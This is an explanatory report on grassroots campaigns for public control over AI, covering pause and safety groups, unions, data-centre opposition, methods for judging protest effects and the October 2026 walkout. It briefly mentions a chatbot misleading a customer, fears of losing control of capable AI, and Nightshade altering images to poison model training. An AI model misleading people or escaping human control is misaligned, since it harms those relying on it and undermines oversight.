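# Grassroots campaigns for public control over AI: what they have tried and what it has achieved

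## What public control over AI means and who is campaigning for it

Public control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside the AI companies have the power to decide what those companies build and how anyone may use it. They can exercise that power through government, through bargaining such as union contract negotiations, or by deciding directly. Campaigns for public control multiplied from 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT brought AI into everyday use, and became much larger in 2026. Their supporters include researchers who fear human extinction and homeowners who object to noisy data centers nearby, and their demands vary widely.

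Much of the argument is about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Such models power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train and run them in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of local electricity and water.

### Who decides now

The leaders of a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide which frontier models to build and when to release them. Investors also have a large influence because the work costs so much. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argued in 2025 that building ever bigger models takes enormous resources, which the AI companies own and control. An outsider who wants a different kind of frontier model cannot simply build one.

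Governments' power over AI is patchy. US state legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025, as Computer Weekly reported, but in December of that year President Trump signed an executive order that aims to stop states from regulating it. Using a federal law or order to override state laws on the same subject is called preemption. Town and county boards rule on land and building permits, so they can refuse a data centre even though they have no authority over the models inside it. This power is probably one reason why local protests against data centres have become the most visible opposition to AI, a trend Mills Rodrigo observed in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026).

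One objection is that nobody elected the people who control AI. Irreplaceable, a US campaign organisation, describes executives in "a few rooms in Northern California" trying to write the future of civilisation. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called unilateral decisions by a small group the biggest risk, and added that only a few countries can compete for dominance while some 200 others have little control. Campaigners also object that electricity bills are rising, jobs are being lost and artists' work is being taken without payment, and that the people affected never agreed to any of this.

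Some of the people building AI also warn that it is dangerous. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* collects their warnings from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic looks for failures in the company's safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Campaigners question why anyone should take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

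The investor Marc Andreessen, one of those who want the companies left alone, wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," reasoning that better AI would have prevented some deaths. Molnar (2026), in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, treats that claim as part of a wider rhetoric of inevitability that closes off debate about who should choose. But Andreessen's claim does not fully answer the case for public control, because it is about how fast to develop AI, and a public with real control could still choose to go fast.

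### Four demands that slogans run together

Some campaigners want a pause or freeze, which would halt the development of more capable AI until developers or governments meet stated conditions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that grew up around the same time, opposes building highly capable general-purpose systems until people can safely control them, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. A moratorium is a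 temporary legal ban, and in these campaigns it usually applies to new data centres. A town can pass one, but that doesn't stop companies from training models elsewhere.

Regulation by law lets development continue under rules, which can be broad or narrow. Humans in Control, a US group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants companies and governments to answer for the harm AI does, and hopes eventually for a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. A union whose members include mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider, backs a much narrower rule, a California bill that would forbid AI therapy unless a licensed professional remains responsible for the care.

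A third group of campaigners wants workers and communities to have a veto, or a share of the gains. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter in 2025 whose demands included "no AI without employee voices". Staff at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter won contract terms that protect them from being replaced by generative AI. But having a share of the gains can turn people against a veto. Mills Rodrigo describes how the US building trades, the construction unions whose members build data centres, have had so much work from the boom that they fight data-centre moratoriums.

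Finally, some campaigners want the public to decide directly. Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies and treat their decisions on AI as binding. In these assemblies, ordinary people selected by lottery hear evidence and deliberate. The group says it opposes "Big Tech's undemocratic control" of AI, not AI itself or technology in general.

One of these demands could be met without the others. A government could order a pause without consulting anyone, and a citizens' assembly could vote for faster development. The companies could even slow down on their own terms, which would give campaigners for a pause a good part of what they want but give the public no control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve.

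Irreplaceable's slogan, "a say, a stake, a slowdown", combines several of the demands. "A say" means that everyday Americans, rather than companies, decide how and where AI gets used. "A stake" means an economy that works for everyone, which leaves open whether the money would come through wages, taxes or ownership. "A slowdown" means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. That is narrower than "Freeze AI Now", the demand of the walkout Irreplaceable organised in October 2026. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding federal rules by 2030, so the public's say would in practice come through regulation by Congress rather than direct decisions.

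### The families of campaigner

AI safety groups worry most about losing control of very capable systems. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, had chapters in 15 countries by August 2026. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Laiba Rehman, one of its British volunteers, has put an astrophysics degree on hold in the belief that AI could cause human extinction within two years. Stop AI, a smaller group from Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators to ban superintelligence.

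Unions bargain over AI in their members' workplaces. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication about protest movements, calls unions perhaps the most important front line of resistance, though the building trades are clearly not part of it. Some unions cooperate across borders. IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry* is a joint manifesto by video game workers' organisations in Britain, Ireland, Spain and Italy.

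Climate and environmental groups, such as the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, took up the issue because of the power and water that data centres consume. Yoder reported in *Climate activists take on a new foe* (2026) that, with climate policy stalled, activists found new motivation in local fights they had some chance of winning.

Residents who oppose data centres may have no opinion about AI in general. They complain about noise, strained water supplies, rising electricity prices and tax breaks for buildings that offer few permanent jobs. Seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of an AI data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, Engelfried (2026) found that the movement was winning in both Democratic and Republican parts of the country.

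Tech workers press their employers through open letters and, increasingly, by joining unions, as Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes. Artists and writers object mainly to companies training models on their work without permission. British photographers and journalists raised this complaint at a meeting in the House of Commons in June 2026, according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). Other artists use software such as Nightshade, which alters images so that models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things.

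Data workers sort and label the data used to train AI models, often for low pay and far from the companies that profit. In February 2025, 339 data workers in Kenya founded the Data Labelers Association, which had close to 900 members by May 2026.

Coalitions span all of these. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes what it calls a "race to replace" people, and its opening paragraph touches on jobs, national security, privacy, childhood and faith.

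### What "grassroots" means, and who disputes it

A grassroots campaign is started by ordinary people and relies mainly on their time, rather than on the resources of a party, a company or a few large donors. Pull The Plug and Humans in Control both call themselves grassroots. Critics most often dispute the label when it is applied to groups that warn of AI catastrophe, because some organisations in that field are rich. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021.

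The dispute intensified in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Twitter accounts responded by claiming that those who warn about AI were running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism, but also finds that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusation for their own reasons. Johnston runs the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

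Both can be true, and neither shows whether the volunteers are real. Neighbours who turn up at a county hearing are clearly grassroots. Irreplaceable is harder to classify. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, so experienced organisers built it first and then invited the public in. It is fair to ask who funds such a group, but perhaps better to ask who makes its decisions.

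### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- June 2018: Google says it will not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI analysis of drone footage, after staff protests.
- May 2020: Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, abandons a "smart city" project in Toronto that had met long public opposition.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
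- May 2023: Hollywood screenwriters begin a strike in which AI is one of the issues.
- 2024: Activists in California form Stop AI.
- February 2025: Kenyan data workers found the Data Labelers Association.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- January 2026: Vael Gates founds Humans in Control.
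- March 2026: A coalition issues the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
- 20 May 2026: Researchers and journalists launch the AI Resist List.
- June 2026: New York passes a statewide moratorium on data centres.
- August 2026: Irreplaceable launches.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable and its partners hold a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses.
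- November 2026: Measures against data centres succeed at the US midterm elections.
- December 2026: US unions remain split over data centres.

### A movement in many countries

Many of the events in that timeline are American, but the movement extends beyond the United States. In India, citizens' groups worried about water and electricity have protested in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam, where Amazon and a partnership of Google and Adani plan very large data centres. Thailand and the Canadian city of Hamilton have temporarily halted data-centre construction.

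The best single guide to this spread is the *AI Resist List*, an online database of campaigns. The journalist Karen Hao led the project, with the Distributed AI Research Institute, the British nonprofit We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. The list opened with roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", according to *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (2026). It sorts the examples by nine "pillars", including data, labour, funding and public narrative. Its makers think these pillars hold the industry up and that a campaign works by weakening one of them.

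The campaigns vary widely. In Japan, a union petitioned a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helps set wages, and the case ended in a settlement in the union's favour. Campaigners in Uruguay demanded information about a Google data centre planned for Canelones. Residents of Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago in Chile, posed as a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 questions from people in 68 countries, to make users think about what they hand over to machines.

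Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from the Global Majority, a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas. Molnar, whose laboratory helped to build the list, says the researchers deliberately focused on those places, so the figure does not show where most activism happens. The list, which its makers call a sample, is good evidence that people resist AI in many countries and by many methods, but it does not show how many people do so or how often they succeed.

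### Is "AI" too vague a target?

Some sympathetic critics doubt that the single word "AI" can usefully cover so many grievances. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, point out that it may refer to a mathematical technique, a particular model, an app, the buildings behind it or a future machine that does not exist. Claims about one of these often don't apply to another. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.

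Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the vagueness of the term "AI" helps the companies that sell it. Executives promise that AI will help to solve climate change, and use that promise to justify more data centres. But the programs most useful to climate science are mainly small predictive ones, while the large language models driving the construction of data centres need vastly more energy. Because both are called "AI", companies can use the small programs' reputation to justify the large models' energy use. Luccioni and LaCroix also think that laws to govern "AI" in general are bound to fail, and that talk of a single, all-powerful AI works as advertising for the companies.

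The charge that warnings about AI are advertising is the weakest part of the case. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Alexander adds that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This makes it hard to believe that the warnings began as a way to increase sales, though they could help sales now.

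Organisers reply, more practically, that a broad target attracts more supporters. Irreplaceable says the companies are betting that public anger will stay fragmented, and it aims to join anger over bills, layoffs and children into one movement. Its October walkout had 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. They probably would not all support a narrower demand, such as a limit on the computing power a company may use in training.

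A campaign can also keep the broad word "AI" and define it. The *AI Resist List* compares "AI" to "transportation", which covers everything from bicycles to rockets, and then defines its target as large-scale generative systems and the companies that lead their development. How much a vague definition weakens a campaign depends on its demand. New York's moratorium applies to buildings and Kickstarter's contract to the replacement of staff, so both can work without an agreed definition of AI. A demand to "freeze AI" needs one, because somebody has to say which systems must stop. A precise demand may also win supporters. Sloan, a novelist who joined a march in favour of a pause, was drawn as much as anything by its having an objective that someone could conceivably meet.

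## How to tell whether a campaign has worked

A campaign for public control over AI may draw a crowd, get into the newspapers or win over the public without changing any decision about AI. Judging a campaign therefore means asking how much has changed, and then how much of that change the campaign caused.

### A ladder of outcomes

The outcomes below run roughly from the easiest to reach to the hardest.

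| Rung | What would show it | Why it may lead no further |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | An independent count of the people at an event | Those who came already agreed, and then went home |
| Press attention | Coverage in outlets the campaign does not run | Reporters describe the event and ignore the demand |
| Public opinion | A shift between polls that ask the same question | People agree but care more about other issues |
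| A promise | A public commitment by a company or politician | Whoever made the promise can drop it |
| A binding rule | A law, court order, refused permit or contract term | Nobody checks whether anyone obeys |
| Enforcement | Inspections, or fines that companies actually pay | Companies comply and do much the same thing elsewhere |
| A change in what AI is built | Models, products or data centres that differ from what companies had planned | Companies may change back later |

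Most campaigns have a theory of change, the chain of steps by which they expect their actions to produce the result they want. Organisers of a march might expect a big crowd to attract reporters, the coverage to shift opinion, and politicians to respond with a law. Each step depends on different people, who have their own reasons to act or not. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has an even chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before. It takes six steps to get from turnout to a change in what AI is built, so the chance of completing all six is one in 64.

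Public opinion often doesn't lead to action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message beforehand, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, yet parties in Europe and the US barely mentioned the subject in their platforms. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition on the subject, but about 3% did.

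Binding rules can also stall. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how people in Idaho challenged a formula that the state used to set their budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula, but by 2026 the state had still not finished doing so.

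Campaigns sometimes change what a company does without first winning a binding rule. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' use of its chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. But a company that changes course voluntarily keeps the power to decide. For anyone who wants public control, an enforced, binding rule is therefore an achievement in itself, not just a step towards different products.

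### The outcome nobody can observe

The effect of a campaign is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome with the campaign − outcome without it

The last term is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody can observe. Suppose a county turns down six of ten proposed data centres after residents protest. If it would have turned down five anyway, the protests stopped only one. A campaign can also have worked even when things are getting worse, since they might have got worse still without it.

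Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the campaign. They can look at the same place before the campaign, but other things will have changed since. They can also look at places that had no campaign, but those places probably differed from the start, which may be why nobody campaigned there.

Dates can rule out some claims about what a campaign caused. The October 2026 walkout cannot have caused the Sanders and Casar bill or Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, because both came the month before. Earlier campaigning may still have contributed to them.

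### Common mistakes

An easy mistake is to count only the successful campaigns. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) found that nonviolent campaigns to change a government or win independence were about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. But *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) points out that failed nonviolent campaigns are the hardest kind to find in the historical record, because violence attracts reporters and successful campaigns get into history books whatever their methods. The political scientist Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns that were missing from the book's data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

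Dworschak then tested how much such gaps matter and found that adding just one failed nonviolent campaign to the book's main statistical analysis was enough, on average, to overturn the result. Dworschak concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, not that peaceful resistance fails. Anyone who collects inspiring examples of resistance to AI risks leaving similar gaps, since the collection will not include campaigns that died out before a reporter noticed them.

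Another mistake is to credit protest with a change that opinion or cost had already brought about. A majority already wanted intervention in late 2024, before the large campaigns of 2026, so campaigners who point to a similar majority now cannot claim to have created it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a survey in Britain in which 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, but it does so to argue for building a mass movement, not to show what one had achieved.

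Outsiders find it hard to judge how much an institution stood to lose by giving way. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set school-leavers' exam grades, students protested, and the government withdrew it. The students deserve some credit, but the government also had an easy alternative, which was to use teachers' assessments. Pi and colleagues argue that an institution's view of what it would lose by giving way can matter as much as the protest, or more.

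Finally, people on both sides supply their own figures. PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people attended the London march it helped to organise on 28 February, and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Both claims may well be right, but they come from the organisers. On the other side, when Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, nearly half of the people affected had their hours cut substantially, but state officials stressed that some had gained hours. Data-centre counts have a further problem, because a company may still build a project that protesters have delayed.

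Sources can disagree widely about turnout, even for a single day. For *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues gathered attendance figures for the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 from the movement itself, the *New York Times* and a think tank. The total ranged from 440,000 to 810,000, depending on how they combined the three sources.

### A study that used the rain

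The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and big government, held its first large national event in April 2009, with rallies on the day Americans' tax returns are due. In November 2010 the Republicans won the House of Representatives by a landslide. It is hard to tell whether the rallies contributed, because places with big rallies were probably more conservative to begin with and might have voted the same way without them.

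Madestam and colleagues avoided this problem by using rainfall. Fewer people go to a rally when it rains, and rain on one particular day should have nothing to do with local politics. They compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 drier ones, adjusting for each county's chance of rain at that time of year and for population, income, race and past votes. The rainy counties show roughly what happened in similar places that had smaller rallies, so they give an estimate of the missing counterfactual.

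On average about 0.16% of a county's population attended. Rain reduced that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. In the 2010 House elections, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points lower in the counties where it had rained on the rally. Dividing the lost votes by the lost protesters gives the votes per protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The study's own estimate, from unrounded figures, is that each extra protester was associated with 12.6 extra Republican votes a year and a half later. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 21 votes, but even the low end is well above the one vote a protester could cast. Democratic votes hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies mainly got more Republican voters to the polls.

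The data also cover several kinds of outcome. Local newspapers in dry areas ran about one more article each on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, though the difference mostly disappeared afterwards, returning only around a few big dates. Dry counties had about 13% more local organisers in 2010. Strong support for the movement was about six percentage points higher in dry districts in October 2010, and their representatives in Congress cast roughly one more conservative vote that year, out of the 24 that a conservative lobby group scored. Madestam and colleagues note that many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless.

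The figure of 12 votes is valid only if rain affected later votes solely by keeping people away from the rallies. But rain could also have dampened the mood of those who came, so that fewer became activists, or deterred camera crews. If so, part of the effect attributed to crowd size came from the rally's mood or media coverage. The simpler finding, that places with a dry rally later voted more Republican, does not depend on this assumption.

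Madestam and colleagues also checked whether this pattern could have arisen by chance. Rainy and dry counties had voted much alike in 2008. They then repeated the analysis using rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies. When they combined all their measures, none of those days produced as large an effect in the same direction. The result for the Republican vote share alone is less secure, since about 4% of the other days produced a larger effect in that direction.

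This would be hard to repeat for AI. Tea Party groups held rallies in 542 counties, enough for rain to ruin many and spare many, while the October 2026 walkout covered 50 cities and campuses. The walkout also came only two weeks before the midterm elections, whereas Tea Party organisers had a year and a half to form local groups from people who met at rallies. Madestam and colleagues think such personal contact was a main cause of the effect. Tea Party supporters also had an obvious party to vote for, which people angry about AI mostly lack.

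An even bigger obstacle is that the method compares places. It can detect an effect on a county's votes or its representative's behavior. But a company's decision to train a new frontier model affects every county at once, so comparing rainy counties with dry ones can't show whether protesters influenced it.

### The 3.5% rule

Many activists look for a number of people that is enough to win. They usually cite Chenoweth's finding that governments had not withstood a challenge once 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, which has about 340 million people, that would be about 11.9 million.

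All of them would have to take part in the same event, because Chenoweth counted the crowd at its peak, not everyone who joined over the months. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group, illustrates how demanding this is with the Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020. An estimated 15 to 26 million people joined those protests at some point, but not all on the same day.

It is doubtful whether the rule applies to AI. Commons Library, an online collection of material for activists, explains that the rule is based on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. A campaign counted as a success only if it fully achieved its aim within a year of its peak and had clearly helped cause the result. The data did not include campaigns for reform, and Chenoweth warns that the rule may not hold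 for them. A huge crowd can bring down a government partly because officials and soldiers change sides. It is much less clear who would have to change sides to stop a company from training a model, perhaps in another country.

Even among revolutions, the 3.5% rule has exceptions. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes it as a tendency, not a law, and reports that an uprising in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population had joined it at its peak. The movements in the data were also not aiming for 3.5%, since nobody had heard of the rule. They drew their crowds after long organising, and a campaign that pursues the number without that work may draw a crowd with much less organisation behind it.

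Chenoweth also notes that most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5% of the population, so an AI campaign with a few thousand supporters has not failed just because it is 11.9 million short of that threshold.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues looked at disputes about AI itself. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results. After sifting these and adding cases from two earlier academic collections and from the news, they had 87 candidates. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body, and dropped those that were only manifestos or online arguments. They stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning anything new from them, and ended with 43.

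They sort the results into four levels. At the individual level, people who suffered harm get compensation or have a decision reversed. At the system level, an institution repairs or abandons the AI system. At the structural level, there are changes in law, policy or the way an institution works. For example, survivors of deepfake abuse campaigned for the Take It Down Act, a US federal law against it. The remaining level is for disputes that changed little or nothing. The levels don't form a sequence, and a campaign can win a structural change while the people who first complained get nothing.

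The institutions under challenge, which include governments and police forces as well as companies, rarely just gave in. Pi and colleagues identify six ways in which they fought back:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.
- They denied the harm or played it down. Cruise, a self-driving car company, at first left out of its account to regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.
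- They tried to limit who could challenge them and where. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not cover it because it was based in New York. A court disagreed.
- They defended the technology. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called the exam algorithm "robust".
- They kept information back. In Peculiar, Missouri, a developer's confidentiality agreements prevented elected representatives from telling residents about a planned data centre.
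- They conceded a little, or slowly. Amazon carried on with a practice for which a regulator had fined it while it appealed against the fine.

Delay is especially useful to an institution that has already lost, so a win on paper is weak evidence of enforcement. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs its own pressure.

The disputes that ended quickly include those over the British exam grades, Stanford University's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, and two chatbots whose operators shut them down. All four ended within the year they began. In each case the harm was immediate, it was obvious who had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter was famous, but the harm it warned of lay in the future and its demand went against the commercial direction of a whole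 industry. Pi and colleagues put it among the cases with little or no result. That is discouraging for campaigns to freeze AI, which face the same two obstacles.

The 43 cases cannot show how often campaigns succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose them for variety and good documentation, and acknowledge that quieter disputes are missing. The cases also don't establish why campaigns succeed. The researchers inferred which conditions mattered from cases whose outcomes they already knew, and the exam protest differed from the pause letter in too many ways to say which difference was decisive. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require predicting the outcomes of a new set of disputes before they were known.

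### What researchers know about AI protests

No experiment or survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how a protest about AI affected public opinion, policy or a company. The British research group Social Change Lab states in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" even on how to mobilise people around the governance of AI. The group proposed to test messages about different harms, such as job losses and AI warfare, on about 1,600 people. This would help to show what brings people to a protest, but would not measure the protest's effects.

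The closest thing to an experiment on this is a study by Battiston and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to read a short statement by a fictitious politician or no statement at all. A pessimistic statement about AI and jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But none of the statements led to more action. Willingness to sign a petition fell by about three percentage points among people who had read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and the political messages reduced engagement overall. This suggests that an argument can persuade people without recruiting them. The finding may not apply to protests, because reading three paragraphs alone at a screen is very different from seeing neighbours march past, and the experiment took place before AI became a mass cause.

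*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses survey data from five countries to look for likely activists. It identifies two receptive groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", and recommends talking to them about everyday harms, such as threats to jobs and mental health, to build demand for regulation. This too is evidence about who might act. The gap between the 43% who said they would sign a petition and the 3% who did is a reason to discount what people say about whether they will act.

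Better evidence need not be expensive. For *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, Social Change Lab had the pollster YouGov survey about 2,000 people before a wave of climate protests, another 2,000 during it and 2,000 more when most of it was over. Researchers could do the same around the next large AI protest. Three polls cannot separate the protest's effect from that of other news at the time, but polling towns with and without a march at the same time would help.

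## Walkouts and marches

People who want to slow or stop frontier AI have marched past company offices in London and San Francisco, and on 20 October 2026 they held a walkout across the United States. The crowds have been small. A few hundred people joined the February march in London, and a few dozen came to each walkout site for which reporters gave a figure.

### From worry to pressure

For a march to influence a law, some of the people who worry about AI have to turn up, and some of those have to stay involved by leaving a phone number, coming to a meeting and taking on a job. These members then have to convince politicians that ignoring them will lose them votes. Much of a march's value therefore lies in the organisation it leaves behind. The Tea Party's 2009 rallies, for instance, left more local organisers in places where dry weather let more people attend.

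Few people who worry about AI join a march, and fewer still become active members of a campaign. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 worried residents marched and one in ten marchers became an active member, a city with 300,000 worried residents would produce 300 marchers and 30 active members. Thirty people who write letters and visit offices can get one legislator's attention, especially if few other voters mention AI, but they are no threat to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one reason people who protest outside OpenAI's offices often address their demands to Congress.

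A crowd can also show politicians how much people care in a way that a poll can't, because answering a pollster takes a minute and commits nobody to anything, while a march takes an afternoon. The more people give up to take part, the stronger the evidence that they care. A weekday walkout should therefore count for more than a weekend march, provided that people leave something they were supposed to be doing.

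The word "walkout" comes from labour disputes, but a student walkout works differently from a strike. Strikers stop production, so the employer loses output and the workers lose pay until one side gives in. When students leave a lecture, OpenAI loses nothing, and the university loses very little. The students can attract attention and recruit others, but they cannot stop the work they object to. Most of the people who could stop it by walking out work for the AI companies and their suppliers.

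Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, blurred the difference between walkouts and marches when it told supporters "They walked out in 1982" and that it was now their turn. It was referring to the march for a nuclear freeze in New York's Central Park, which was held on a Saturday and was not a walkout.

### Irreplaceable's plan for 2030

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and held its walkout about ten weeks later. It has published a year-by-year plan that ends with binding federal regulation of AI by 1 January 2030:

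- In 2026 it wants to build a base, starting from existing anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and harm to children, and to bring "millions of people into the fight".
- In 2027 it wants workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders to agree on a federal agenda with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations.
- In 2028, a presidential election year, it will ask every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in return for the movement's support.
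- In 2029 it will press the new president and Congress to pass a law within their first hundred days. Members of Congress who side with the companies are to face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall".
- By the first day of 2030 the rules should be in force, including a legal barrier to developing AI that endangers people or the planet.

Irreplaceable's theory of change includes dates, which few campaigns publish, so it is unusually easy to check. The dates also show that the October walkout was meant to find supporters and did not need to win anything by itself.

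The first target looks out of reach, because less than a month of 2026 is left and nothing suggests that Irreplaceable has brought in millions of people. The town halls would also take a much larger organisation. Sending 200 people to one meeting in each of the 435 House districts would take 87,000 people, spread across the country rather than gathered in a few university cities. The plan needs them only in districts where the member sides with the companies, but nobody can know in advance which those will be.

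The end of the timetable is tight too. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so the first hundred days end around 30 April. If Congress passed the law by then, federal agencies would have eight months to write detailed rules. Agencies often take longer, and companies can challenge the rules in court. Congress could save time by writing the main prohibitions into the law itself, but it would then have to settle the hardest questions, such as which systems to prohibit, within the hundred days.

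The slogan is "Freeze AI Now," but the plan is for Congress to act in 2029. Parents worried about chatbots in schools might accept that wait, but campaigners who fear extinction within two years would think it far too long.

### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable first asked people to sign a petition and register for the walkout, promising to tell them the nearest site once it had confirmed the locations. It later added a button to its website inviting anyone to host a new walkout. By then the list of partner organisations had grown from 18 to 22. Open hosting let the event spread quickly without a large staff, but the number of sites mostly shows how many people offered to host and is a poor guide to how many came.

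The figure of 50 cities and campuses comes from KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, which mentioned rallies in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. Its reporter found about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office in the city's Bayview district. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

The Boston rally drew "dozens" of people, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026), although Boston should have been one of the stronger sites. The Massachusetts AI Action Network, a local group, sponsored the rally, which was due to run from one to three in the afternoon outside the State House. Organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze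 on AI development* (2026). Professors also planned to join, according to Adame's *‘It’s a black box’* (2026). Even if 100 people came and all were students, that would average about 14 from each of the seven institutions.

The most important person there may have been Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, who told the crowd that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors". He can reach far more people than the crowd on the steps, though a speech doesn't commit the union to do anything.

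In New York State, students walked out at Fordham University and at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens took part at Purchase but gave no figure for Fordham. The students' reasons mostly concerned their own lives. Ryan Dolinsky, a final-year student of mathematics, computer science and social sciences, worried that AI would take the entry-level jobs, such as coding, that graduates apply for. Zoe Marks, also a final-year student, said that people could no longer write basic essays without AI.

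Those worries are not a direct argument for a freeze, because halting the development of new models would leave in place the existing ones, which can already write essays and code. News 12 described the students as calling for stronger regulation, and KQED described a pause that would give Congress and the public time to set rules. The Boston organisers wanted a national freeze, which on its own would not bind companies in other countries. Because these demands differed, a legislator who wanted to satisfy all the protesters would have had trouble knowing what to vote for.

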